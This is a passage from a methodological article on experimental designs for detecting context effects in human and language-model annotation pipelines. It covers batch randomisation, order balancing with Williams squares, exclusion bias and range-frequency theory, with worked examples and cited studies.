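# Experimental designs for detecting context effects in annotation pipelines

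## What counts as a context effect, and what an experiment has to separate

Data annotation means attaching labels to data, such as a score for a student's essay, a category for a social media post, or a verdict on which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers use these labels to train and test AI systems. The annotators are people or language models, and they seldom see an item alone, because items arrive in batches or beside rival answers. A *context effect* is a change in the label the same annotator gives the same item, caused by the other items or by a value on the screen, such as an earlier annotator's score.

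Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give better answers. It pays people to score responses from 1 to 5 and gives each annotator a batch of 20. This is an ordinary batch size. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) analysed a dataset in which ten workers labelled each batch of 20 items. The company then uses the scores to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, it trains the chatbot to write responses that get high numbers from the reward model.

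A response that received a 3 only because it followed a brilliant one enters the training data as a 3 like any other. This is hard to correct later. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically contain the prompts, responses and choices, often with timestamps, but seldom a record of what the annotator had seen before. Anyone who wants to measure context effects therefore has to plan for it while collecting the labels.

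What counts as context depends on the form of the label. A *rating* attaches a number to a single response, so the context is the rest of the batch, especially the responses the annotator has already scored. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for instance, collected 25 ratings from 1 to 5 for each response. In a *pairwise choice*, the annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The item here is the pair, so a response looking good beside a bad rival is part of what the label measures, not a context effect. Context comes from earlier pairs, or from a third response added to the comparison set (the responses displayed for a single choice). A *ranking* puts several responses in order, and each of them is context for the choice between any two others. In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), annotators compared several responses at once, after existing reward models had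 ranked them as initial guidance. That ranking adds a *displayed anchor*, a score or suggested label that the annotator sees before judging.

### Potential labels

The exact definition borrows its notation from causal inference. For a treatment with two levels, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) writes Y_i(1) and Y_i(0) for the outcomes that unit i would have with and without the treatment. In the same way, let Y(i, j, c) be the label that annotator j gives item i in context c. A context effect exists if

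Y(i, j, c) ≠ Y(i, j, c′)

for some pair of contexts c and c′. If Maria would give response 12 a 3 after a run of strong responses and a 4 after a run of weak ones, the effect of the strong run, compared with the weak one, is −1.

With a human annotator, only one of the two labels is available. Maria can score response 12 again next to other responses, but by then she may remember it or be more tired. Experimenters therefore usually estimate an average difference instead of the individual one. If they randomly assign a context to each item, the difference between the mean labels in the two contexts estimates the mean of Y(i, j, c) − Y(i, j, c′) over items and annotators.

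A language model is easier to study because it can label the same item in two fresh prompts with no memory of the first. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe a model that graded a student's correct answer as correct when the answer was alone in the prompt. The model graded the same answer as partially correct in two random batches of 25 answers, and as correct in a third. Renaming the item keys or rewording the instruction did not change the verdict within a batch.

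Most pipelines assume that context effects do not occur. In causal inference, this assumption is called *no interference between units*, meaning that the outcome for one unit does not depend on the treatment of the others. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies it to reviewers of scientific papers, whose work is a form of annotation. The quality of reviewer r's review of paper p must not depend on who else reviews p, or on which other papers r has to review. The first condition is realistic where reviewers cannot see each other's reports before submitting their own, though a displayed anchor would violate it. The second is less certain, since a reviewer may feel more or less confident depending on the other papers they were assigned. The study names these "batch effects" as a possible violation and leaves testing for them to future work.

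Xie and Alanwar need a stronger condition, *separability*, under which an item's label is the same in every context. This also excludes effects of the item's own position. For example, an annotator who grows more generous towards the end of every batch, whatever it contains, violates separability even though no item has influenced another.

### The parts of a context and the directions of an effect

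Xie and Alanwar split a batch context into membership, order and slot. The other terms below describe which way a label shifts and how the influence spreads through a session. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Which other items are in the batch | Response 12 gets a 4 among weak responses and a 3 among expert ones |
| Order | The sequence in which the other items appear | With the same 19 neighbours, response 12 drops to a 3 when the best of them come just before it |
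| Slot | The position of the item itself | Response 12 gets a 3 as the first item and a 4 as the last |
| Contrast effect | The label moves away from the quality of the surrounding items | A fair answer gets a 2 after three superb ones |
| Assimilation effect | The label moves towards the quality of the surrounding items | The same fair answer gets a 4 after three superb ones |
| Carryover | An earlier item, or the label it received, influences a later label | An annotator who has just clicked 5 is more likely to click 5 again |
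| Drift | Labelling changes over a session, whichever items came before | Scores creep upwards from the first hour to the third |

Contrast and assimilation both occur, even within one kind of task. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) reviews two experiments in which people judged how relevant documents were to a search query. Scholer and colleagues controlled the quality of the first 20 documents and measured how people labeled the next 28. Labels were lower after a good start and higher after a poor one, with a net difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Shokouhi and colleagues showed documents in pairs and found the opposite effect, with a perfect first document making a "perfect" label for the second more likely. An experimenter should therefore not assume a direction in advance. An average effect of zero also doesn't prove that context is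 harmless, because contrast in some annotators can cancel assimilation in others.

Drift in scores over a session is easy to mistake for a context effect. In routine labelling for Microsoft's search engine Bing, Thomas and colleagues found that scores on a 100-point scale rose by about 1.09 points per hour of a session. If the weak items in a batch come early, this rise will look like contrast for the items that follow.

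### Other reasons why labels differ

Two labels for the same response can differ for reasons unrelated to context. Some annotators are severe and score everything low. Annotators also differ in which parts of the scale they use. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports that one annotator put 391 of 1,000 texts at exactly 0 and 234 at exactly 100, while the others used the middle of the scale more. If severe annotators get the batches with the strongest responses, their low scores will look like a contrast effect.

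Stable disagreement is more specific than severity. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. These two will disagree about the same responses every time, whatever other responses appear alongside them. Item difficulty differs from both, since a response that is hard to judge gets scattered labels from everybody. Difficulty also leaves more room for context to affect the labels. Xie and Alanwar found far fewer changed decisions on an easy task, judging the star rating of a review, than on grading short answers or spotting harmful comments.

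Last comes momentary inconsistency, the variation that remains when the same person judges the same thing twice; in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. A label that flips between two contexts is weak evidence on its own, then, because it might have flipped in an unchanged context too. One way to keep the sources apart is to write the label as a sum:

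Y(i, j, c) = q_i + s_j + d_ij + k_ijc + e

Here q_i is the item's general standing, s_j the annotator's severity, d_ij the annotator's stable taste for this item, k_ijc the shift produced by the context, and e the momentary noise, which is larger for difficult items. A single round of ordinary labelling gives only their total. The designs in the later sections isolate k, and statistical models can then estimate its *variance component*, the part of the total variance in labels that comes from context.

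### Why agreement does not rule out a context effect

Many annotation teams check their labels by having several annotators label the same items and computing how often they agree. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec object in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) that annotators can agree while they all apply the same flawed assumption. A shared context produces this kind of agreement without anyone misunderstanding the task.

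In this example with invented labels, two teams of three annotators score the same four responses. W is excellent, Y is poor, and X and Z are middling and equally good. Every annotator scores all four and is subject to the same contrast effect.

| Response | Team 1, in the order W, X, Y, Z | Team 2, in the order Y, X, W, Z |
|---|---|---|
| W (excellent) | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| X (middling) | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |
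| Y (poor) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Z (middling) | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |

Annotators within each team agree perfectly, but Team 1 rates Z two points above X and Team 2 rates X two points above Z. Both teams read the same items, with X and Z in the same slots, so only the order of the other items differed. A company that employed only Team 1 could not detect this, and hiring 30 more people to read the batch in the same order would only make the company more confident in Team 1's ratings.

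According to Mathur and colleagues, the usual practice in crowdsourcing is to shuffle the items once, when the batch is made up, and show every worker the same order. They examined machine translation scores given by at least 15 workers per batch, and compared translations that followed a high-scoring sentence with those that followed a low-scoring one. With one worker per translation, the gap was 0.18 on scores standardised by each worker's own mean and spread. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12.

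The arithmetic behind this is short. Let τ² be the variance of the shift that a random context gives an item, and σ² the variance of everything that differs independently between annotators. If n annotators share one context, the variance of their mean label is τ² + σ²/n, and extra annotators shrink only the second term. If each annotator gets a separate random context, it is (τ² + σ²)/n. With τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8 points, ten annotators who share a context have a typical error of 0.56 points, against 0.30 for ten with separate contexts. With a hundred annotators the figures are 0.51 and 0.09. (The target here is the item's average label over contexts, which need not equal the label it would get alone.)

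Giving each annotator a different order can lower agreement even as it improves the averages. This may have happened in the Estonian dataset, whose annotators rated texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), each in a different random order. Four months later, two of them rated 250 texts again, most of which had drawn sharply conflicting scores the first time. Their new scores correlated only moderately with their own old ones (0.579 and 0.419). One of the two later said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have unintentionally started looking for signs of objectivity, and so rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This describes a contrast effect. Gailit and colleagues suggest that the different orders may explain part of the disagreement between annotators. The interview is one person's recollection, and nobody manipulated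 the order to test it, but an agreement check would have counted any such influence as ordinary disagreement.

Influences from outside the batch can also be shared. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' preferences in the same direction, and that averaging would not remove this shift. The statistical reasoning is the same as for a shared order. The claim about working conditions is so far a hypothesis with a plan for an audit.

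### Is a context effect an error?

Context effects are not always harmful, because people often judge better when they can compare items. Some researchers create context on purpose. *BatchEval* (2024) puts several texts into one prompt so that a language model can compare them before it scores any of them.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea. Professional translators marked errors in translations one at a time and in side-by-side pairs, and the same three people judged each translation in both settings. Agreement on which translation was better rose in the side-by-side setting, from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German and from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English (on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). By the argument above, this increase proves little, because the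 three annotators also saw the same display.

A second measure from the same experiment, how consistently annotators marked the same error in two translations, is more persuasive. Annotators working from Chinese marked such errors identically in 27% of cases when they saw one translation at a time and in 67% when they saw the two together. Some of that increase could come from copying from one column to the other. But consistency also rose from 27% to 47% between translations that the annotators never saw side by side, which suggests that comparing translations had made them more careful in general.

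How to interpret a context effect also depends on whether each item has a single correct label. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a labelling screen for the same 3,000 tweets. The share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%. They did not vary the neighbouring tweets, but their two interpretations also apply to context effects. If each tweet has one true label, the differences are noise. If the labels from each version are equally valid, the choice of version changes what the dataset measures. Ghafouri and colleagues make a further distinction within the second interpretation. A preference may shift because a new setting brings a legitimate consideration to mind, and that shift gives some information about what the annotator values. But a reward model should not learn variation that merely follows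 the order of presentation.

For the company with batches of 20, how it uses the labels largely determines whether a context effect is an error. Its reward model receives a prompt and a response but nothing about the other 19 items in the batch, so it cannot represent a label that depends on them. Order and slot effects are therefore errors. Membership effects are harder to classify, because seeing the other responses may give annotators a better sense of what good answers look like and bring their scores closer to a well-informed judge's. An experiment that varies only the context can measure how far labels move, but determining whether they moved in the right direction requires an outside standard, such as careful expert labels.

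### Which design identifies which quantity

An experiment cannot always change one part of a context without changing another. For example, giving an item new neighbours also changes the order of the items around it. Xie and Alanwar isolate the effect of batch membership by measuring how much labels vary when an item moves to a new random batch, then subtracting the variation that appears when they only reshuffle the old one. The other designs also compare two conditions that differ in a known way.

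| Design | What the experimenter does | Quantity it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised batches | Draws by lot which items share a batch | The average effect of membership on a label |
| Randomised orders | Gives each annotator a separate random order | Carryover from the previous item, apart from drift |
| Repeated items | Shows an item again to the same annotator, among the same neighbours or among different ones | The flip rate (share of labels that change) due to context, beyond momentary inconsistency |
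| Decoys | Adds an option to a comparison set | The change in the choice between the other options |
| Anchor items | Places a fixed reference item in many batches | The shift in the use of the scale from batch to batch, or the shift that the reference item itself causes |
| Displayed anchors | Shows a randomly chosen score before the judgment | How far the label moves for each point of the displayed score |
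| Variance models | Fits a statistical model to labels from a suitable design | The share of label variance due to item, annotator and context |

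## Randomising which items share a batch

The company with batches of 20 wants to know whether a response's score depends on the other 19 responses in its batch. If it filled the batches in the order the responses arrived, it cannot tell from its existing labels. Responses from the same hour often come from the same version of the chatbot, so responses of similar quality tend to share a batch. High scores would then appear alongside other high scores even if annotators judged each response on its own merits, and this would look like assimilation.

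Assigning items to batches at random removes this pattern. Economists use the same method to study *peer effects* (the influence of classmates, roommates or colleagues on one another), and much of the statistical theory below comes from their work.

### The assignment procedure

Say the company has 600 responses and 30 annotators. It could proceed as follows.

1. A separate panel scores every response, one at a time and in random order. The mean of the panel's scores is the response's *reference quality*. The panel does none of the later labelling.
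2. The experimenter sorts the responses by reference quality into three strata of 200: weak, middling and strong.
3. Each annotator gets 210 responses, 70 drawn at random from each stratum.
4. Ten of the 210, again drawn at random, become single-item batches, which the annotator sees alone on the screen.
5. The experimenter shuffles the remaining 200 and cuts them into ten batches of 20. Every annotator gets a new draw.
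6. For every label, the company stores the annotator, the time, the item's slot and the full list of items in the batch.

The strata balance the items each annotator receives over the whole job but let the mix vary from batch to batch. If every batch contained the same mix of weak and strong responses, all items would have about equally good neighbours on average, leaving no difference in context to compare.

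The single-item batches show whether having neighbours affects scores at all. Suppose that annotators score half a point more harshly in any batch of 20, regardless of its contents. This would show up when those batches are compared with the single items, but not when they are compared with one another. The single items are an imperfect reference because the annotator still remembers earlier batches. Scattering them at random through the session at least keeps them from all falling at the start, when the annotator is fresh, or at the end, when the annotator is tired.

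Making random batches once and giving the same ones to everybody takes less work. The assignment is still random, but response 12 then has the same 19 neighbours for every annotator and, as with a shared order, adding annotators cannot average out their influence. The company also gets far fewer contexts to compare. With fixed batches, 600 responses make 30 sets, however many people label them, whereas the procedure above makes 300 and puts each response into about ten of them.

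Randomising which items share a batch doesn't remove a bias that all batches share. In *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches*, Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues (2015) simulated workers who sometimes ranked the items in a batch and marked only the top few as positive, usually fewer than they should have. Although each item was grouped with different items each time, majority voting did worse as the number of batches per item grew, because extra votes only reinforced the wrong majority.

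### The regression on neighbour quality

The basic analysis is a linear regression:

Y_ij = a_i + s_j + βQ_ij + e_ij

Y_ij is the label that annotator j gave item i, a_i is the item effect, and s_j is the effect of the annotator's severity. Q_ij is the mean reference quality of the other items in the batch where j saw i, and e_ij is everything else. A negative β means contrast and a positive β means assimilation. If β is −0.2, a response scores 0.2 points lower when the mean quality of its neighbours is one point higher. Because the model includes item effects, the estimate compares response 12 in one batch with response 12 in another. Labels from single-item batches have no Q_ij, so the experimenter compares them with the rest separately.

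Random error in the reference quality biases β towards zero. If 60% of the variance in the panel's scores reflects real differences between responses, the estimate will be about 60% of its true size. Averaging over 19 neighbours does not reduce this bias, because it shrinks the real differences between batches and the errors in the same proportion.

Calculating Q from the scores that the same annotator gave the neighbours, instead of from the panel's scores, can make a context effect appear where none exists. Suppose context has no effect, but annotators are more generous in some batches than in others, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while scores within a batch have a standard deviation of 1 point. Regressing each score on the mean of the annotator's 19 other scores in the batch then gives a coefficient of about +0.63, which looks like a large assimilation effect but comes entirely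 from the variation in generosity between batches.

The neighbours' scores may also depend on the item whose label they are supposed to explain, which economists call the *reflection problem*. Zeng (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment*, notes that a shock to a group cannot affect variables fixed before anyone joined it. Reference quality from a separate panel is such a variable.

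Even a clean β can combine two influences, because a regression on neighbour quality gives only their total. Annotators may react to the quality of the neighbours or to the scores they gave them, and these reactions may have opposite signs. Zeng found something similar when she reanalysed data on personality among university students in randomly assigned study groups. Where peers' traits had a positive overall effect, the estimates suggested that a negative effect of peers' later outcomes partly offset a positive effect of the traits themselves.

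The mean is also a crude summary of 19 neighbours. *Randomization Inference for Peer Effects* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2018) studLies a Chinese university that randomly assigns students to four-person dorm rooms. Some students enter through an exam and others by recommendation, so the researchers could define peer effects by the types of a student's roommates, without a parametric model of the grades. For small batches, an annotation team can similarly compare a response's average label when it has no strong neighbours, one, two, and so on.

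### How a fair lottery can imitate contrast

Even with random batches, strong items tend to get slightly weaker neighbours than average, and vice versa, because an item cannot be its own neighbour. In a pool of N items, the deviations from the pool's mean quality add up to zero. If item i lies d points above the mean, the deviations of the other N − 1 items must therefore add up to −d, which is an average of −d/(N − 1) each. The correlation between any two items' quality is −1/(N − 1), or about −0.05 in a pool of 20.

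That seems negligible, but the regression magnifies it, because the mean of several neighbours varies much less than a single item does. Caeyers and Fafchamps (2023), in *Exclusion Bias and the Estimation of Peer Effects*, derive the coefficient that appears in large samples when peers have no effect at all. For batches of m items from pools of N, their formula simplifies to

−(m − 1)/(N − m + 1).

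With a pool of 20, the coefficient is −0.05 for batches of two, −0.25 for batches of five and −0.82 for batches of ten. So a team that split 20 responses into two batches of ten and ran the regression without item effects could find a strong contrast effect even if context had no effect on its annotators' ratings. For the company's batches of 20 from each annotator's 200 responses, the coefficient is −0.10, which is still large enough to mistake for a real effect.

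This bias has appeared in real data. Caeyers and Fafchamps examined golfers randomly placed in tournament groups of three, and Chinese primary school pupils randomly paired within their classes. An ordinary regression rejected random assignment in both datasets, as if good golfers had avoided each other and good pupils had done the same. A test that allowed for the bias did not reject random assignment in either dataset.

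The simplest remedy in annotation is to keep the item effects, a_i, in the regression. The bias arises because an item's own quality affects its label and correlates with the quality of its neighbours, and a_i absorbs the item's own quality. This works only if each item appears in several different batches, which is another reason to draw fresh batches. If each item has only one label, the experimenter can add the item's reference quality to the regression instead, but this removes less of the bias when the reference scores are noisier.

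Other remedies need more data or apply less often. Increasing the pool from 200 to 1,000 responses per annotator shrinks the coefficient to −0.02. Caeyers and Fafchamps also describe a split-sample method by Stevenson, which picks one item at random from each batch to supply the label and uses the others only as neighbours. In batches of 20, this discards 95% of the labels. A method by Guryan and colleagues, which controls for the average of the pool, fails if all pools are the same size, as they are in the company's design.

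### A randomisation test

The experimenter can also leave the bias in place and find out what the regression would show if context did nothing. Since the company drew the batches itself, it can repeat the draw on a computer:

1. Estimate β from the real data.
2. Leave every label attached to its item and annotator, but deal each annotator's items into new imaginary batches by the original procedure.
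3. Recalculate the neighbours' mean quality and estimate β again.
4. Repeat this 9,999 times and count how many imaginary coefficients lie at least as far from their own average as the real one does.

If 40 of 9,999 coefficients from reshuffled batches are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is 41/10,000, or about 0.004. The reshuffled coefficients may not centre on zero. When Caeyers and Fafchamps simulated pools of 20, the whole distribution lay to the left of zero. Comparing the real coefficient with that distribution corrects for the shift.

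*Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (Basse, Ding and colleagues, 2019) shows that such tests are exact in finite samples, so they keep to the promised rate of false alarms however small the study. It also derives the conditions under which simple shuffling is valid. The main practical rule is that each imaginary draw must obey the same restrictions as the real one. For example, if the company made one set of batches for all annotators, each imaginary draw must also give all of them the same set. The imaginary coefficients will then vary more, as they should with only 30 sets of neighbours.

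Labels from the same batch share the annotator's mood and any drift tied to the hour of the session. Reshuffling spreads these labels across different batches, so the reshuffled coefficients vary less than the real one would, and the test produces too many false positives. In a safer version, the analyst chooses one focal item per batch before looking at the labels, keeps that item and its label in place, and reshuffles only the other items. This preserves the link between each focal label and the mood and hour in which it was given. Because this version uses fewer labels, it needs a larger study.

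### Deliberately skewed batches

Random batches of 20 tend to have similar average quality. If response quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of 19 random neighbours has a standard deviation of only 0.23. With β at −0.2, a typical difference between batches shifts a label by about 0.05 points. This is the relevant figure for a company that normally batches items at random. But random batches will almost never place a fair response among 19 superb ones, though this can happen in practice, for instance when a batch contains only answers from the newest model.

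To study such cases, the experimenter builds skewed batches. She selects some middling responses as targets and randomly assigns annotators to two groups, one of which sees the targets among weak responses and the other among strong ones. The difference between the targets' mean labels in the two groups measures the effect of the skew. Each annotator should see only one kind of batch, because somebody who has just scored 19 superb responses will remember them in the next batch. But this means comparing different annotators, whose differences in severity don't cancel as they would if each annotator saw both kinds of batch, so the groups have to be fairly large.

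*Range-frequency theory*, which the psychologist Parducci developed in the 1960s, predicts how far the labels should move. As *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* explains, it treats a judgment as a weighted average of an item's place in the range of the surrounding items and its rank among them:

J_i = wR_i + (1 − w)F_i

R_i is the item's distance from the worst item divided by the distance between the worst and the best. F_i is the share of the other items that rank below it. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. J_i runs from 0 to 1, so 1 + 4J_i is a score from 1 to 5.

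Take a response with a quality of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and let w be 0.5. The other five responses have qualities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 in the low-quality batch, and 10, 60, 70, 80 and 90 in the high-quality batch. Qualities range from 10 to 90 in both batches, so R = (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5. In the low-quality batch, the response is better than four of the other five, so F = 0.8, J = 0.65 and the predicted score is 3.6. In the high-quality batch, it is better than only one, so F = 0.2, J = 0.35 and the predicted score is 2.4. If the worst response in the high-quality batch had a quality of 40 instead of 10, R would also fall to 0.2 and the predicted score would fall to 1.8.

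Keeping the best and worst items the same in both batches, as in this example, isolates the effect of rank. Changing only the endpoints while keeping the target's rank isolates the effect of range. It also matters to compare responses to the same target items, because whole-batch averages can hide an effect of rank. According to *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a person who judges purely by rank (w = 0) gives the same average judgment however the set is skewed, since the ranks are always the same.

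The regression on the neighbours' mean can miss these effects entirely. For example, the response with a quality of 50 could have neighbours of 10, 30, 60, 60 and 90, or of 10, 40, 40, 70 and 90. Both sets have a mean of 50 and the same range, but the response's predicted score is 2.8 with the first and 3.2 with the second. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* makes the related point that a null result is little evidence against rank effects if the experiment wasn't designed to detect them. A careful analyst will therefore add the item's rank and its place in the range to the regression.

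Skewed batches need not be large. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) asked 27 people to sort 30 numbers into five ordered categories without telling them how large the numbers would be. The average number in each category was generally similar after 5, 10 and 30 numbers. The participants could see running averages on the screen, and chatbot responses are harder to compare than integers, but the result suggests that an annotator may settle on a scale early in a batch of 20. If so, a skewed batch that happens to open with typical responses could lose much of its effect.

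### Narrowing the range: listening tests

The most systematic experiment with skewed sets comes from speech synthesis, where listeners rate recordings from 1 to 5 and researchers report the average as a *mean opinion score*. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from an existing test of 187 systems, including natural speech. They ranked the systems by their original scores and repeatedly kept roughly the best half until 11 remained. Each of 200 new listeners took part at only one level. To keep sessions about equally long, they doubled the number of recordings per system each time they halved the number of systems.

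| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 (of 55 pairs) | Largest drop from the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | 304 | 304 | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 1.28 |

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only these 11, many recordings got a 1. The worst of the 11 lost 1.28 points, while the best systems' scores hardly changed and the largest gain was 0.15. Listeners still chose high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality, which fits a compromise between absolute and relative judgment better than pure ranking.

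A narrower range also made it easier to tell similar systems apart. More ratings per system cannot explain all of this, because the test with 93 systems had fewer than half as many per system as the original and still found more differences. The correction for multiple comparisons may explain some of it, because it is stricter when a test compares more pairs.

The size of the drops is less certain. Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the full test with new listeners, so each comparison changes both the context and the listeners. They also chose the top systems by their original scores, some of which will have been high partly by luck. With 304 ratings per system, sampling error is very unlikely to produce a drop of a full point, but a different group of listeners might. The order of the top 11 also changed. The correlation between their new and original scores fell from 0.85 in the test with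 93 systems to 0.42 in the test with 11. A stronger experiment would randomly assign listeners to the wide and narrow tests.

Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, advise reviewers that mean opinion scores from separate listening tests cannot be meaningfully compared. Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of the speech synthesis system Tacotron 2, which scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Many things differed between those tests, but stronger competitors in the later tests would produce this kind of decline. A company that tracks its chatbot's average score from year to year could misread its progress in the same way if every batch contains only the latest answers.

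### Inappropriate comments in batches of five

Yes-or-no labels, like ratings, can depend on the other items in the batch. Zhuang and Young (2015), in *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, studied crowd workers who flagged inappropriate comments on LinkedIn. Workers accepted one comment with a link to a video when every comment in the batch contained a link, but flagged it as inappropriate when it was the only one with a link.

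To test this more generally, Zhuang and Young took comments that trained LinkedIn employees had already labelled and placed each one in two batches with randomly chosen comments on the same post. In one comparison, the batches differed in size. In another, both batches had five comments but differed in how many of the other comments were inappropriate. No worker labelled the same comment twice.

Showing comments in batches rather than alone lowered the rate at which workers wrongly flagged acceptable comments and had no significant effect on how often they caught inappropriate ones, so some context seems to have helped. But the mix of neighbours in a batch caused both kinds of error. Workers were less likely to catch an inappropriate comment if at least one neighbour was also inappropriate (contrast), and more likely to flag an acceptable comment if at least two neighbours were inappropriate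 (assimilation). These effects can cancel in a single β, so the experimenter should estimate β separately for good and bad items.

Zhuang and Young suggest that workers expect a certain number of bad comments per batch. Zhuang and colleagues turned this idea into a model in which a worker judges each comment on its own with probability λ. Otherwise the worker ranks the batch and flags the top few, with the number flagged depending on the worker's expectations rather than the comments. They trained the model on 1,099 batches of five comments, estimated λ at 0.79, and found that workers who ranked would usually flag no comments or one.

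The 21% is not the share of judgments shaped by context, because the model also counts ordinary carelessness as ranking. It treats the employees' verdicts as almost certain, and under this assumption a worker who judged independently would almost never disagree with them. Zhuang and Young's earlier model, fitted to the same labelling task, gave a different result, in which workers tended to flag either none or all of a batch. Fitted models like these depend heavily on their assumptions, whereas comparing the same comment in two random batches does not.

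The model improved the labels when Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 5,267 further batches covering 651 comments. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad comments caught. Majority voting scored 86.1% and the model 90.4%. Lowering the number of votes needed to flag a comment, with the threshold tuned on the training batches, raised the majority-voting score to 88.5%. More than half of the model's gain therefore came from correcting the workers' general reluctance to flag, which requires no information about which comments shared a batch.

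## Randomising order to separate drift from the influence of the previous item

Random batches vary which responses an annotator sees together. The annotator still reads them one after another, and the order within a batch can change the labels through drift over the session or carryover from the previous item. The company would deal with these two effects differently, because shorter sessions reduce drift, but an annotator with a batch of five can still react to the previous response.

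The experimenter measures drift by comparing labels of the same response in early and late slots, after predecessors that are equally good on average. She measures carryover by comparing labels of the same response in the same slot after good and bad predecessors. Suppose response 12 averages 3.4 in slot 3 and 3.1 in slot 18, a drift of −0.3. If it also averages 3.0 in slot 10 after good responses and 3.2 after bad ones, there is a contrast effect of −0.2 as well.

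No single response gets enough labels for this, so a regression pools them all:

Y_jt = a_i + s_j + δt + γQ_j,t−1 + e_jt

Y_jt is the label that annotator j gives in slot t. a_i is again the effect of the item, and s_j the effect of the annotator's severity. δ is the drift per slot, Q_j,t−1 is the reference quality of the previous item, and γ is the carryover from that item. This is the neighbour-quality regression with one neighbour instead of 19, plus a term for the slot.

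Drift can happen in sudden jumps. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which items they found annoying, in random order. Among the items from 2026, one annotator's rate jumped from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. A linear drift term would have spread this jump over the whole job, so an analyst should also try a separate term for each day or session.

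### Three ways to order a batch

The simplest scheme is to shuffle the batch once and show everybody the same order. Each item then has one slot and one predecessor, however many annotators there are. If response 12 always comes in slot 13 after a brilliant response, no regression can separate its item effect, the drift up to slot 13 and the carryover from the previous response. Li and Ding note the same problem in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) for language models that grade a batch repeatedly. If every run uses the same random order, the average labels settle on values that depend on the order drawn.

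Giving each annotator their own random order separates drift from the influence of the previous item, and Mathur and colleagues recommend it. Over many annotators, every item appears in every slot and after every other item about equally often. With few annotators, some of these combinations are missing. A batch of 20 items has 380 possible ordered pairs of neighbours, and each annotator supplies 19 of them. Twenty annotators would produce each pair once on average, but about 36% of the pairs would never occur.

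A *Williams Latin square* removes these gaps. Each item appears once in every slot and directly follows every other item exactly once. Here is one for four responses:

| Annotator | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | X | Z | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | W | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X | W |
| 4 | Z | W | Y | X |

W comes directly before X for annotator 1, before Z for annotator 2 and before Y for annotator 4, and it comes last for annotator 3. To build a square for any even number n, the experimenter numbers the positions in the first row 1, 2, n, 3, n − 1 and so on. Each further row adds 1 to every number in the row above, except that n becomes 1. She then assigns the items to the numbers at random, with a new assignment for each square.

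A batch of 20 items needs 20 annotators per square. According to *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017), an odd number of items needs two squares, so a batch of five takes ten orders. Balancing the influence of items further back takes more squares. If the number of items m is a prime or a power of a prime, m − 1 squares are enough, so four items take 12 orders.

The balance also depends on every planned annotator taking part. *edibble* (2023), a paper about software for planning experiments, gives an example in which raters scored ten Japanese compositions in orders from three Williams squares. The researchers wanted ten raters from each of three groups and got 10, 8 and 11. A ten-item square with two orders missing lacks 18 of its 90 ordered pairs. Annotators who quit partway also leave pairs missing, a problem studied in *Uniformly Balanced Repeated Measurements Designs in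 the Presence of Subject Dropout* (2007). If annotator 4 in the table stops after two responses, Y never follows W and X never follows Y.

Williams squares have a modest benefit over separate random orders. Li and Ding simulated batches of six items and measured how often the best item got the highest average label. They modelled one simulated judge on a language model whose labels depended heavily on the slot, especially the first. For this judge, Williams squares raised the success rate by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points. For another judge, whose labels hardly depended on the slot, the squares made no detectable difference. The squares also helped little when the analyst fitted a regression with terms for the previous label and the first slot instead of averaging the labels. Since most of the imbalance comes from one slot, the gain shrinks as batches grow. For batches of 20 with some dropout,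 separate random orders seem good enough.

### Why the annotator's previous label misleads

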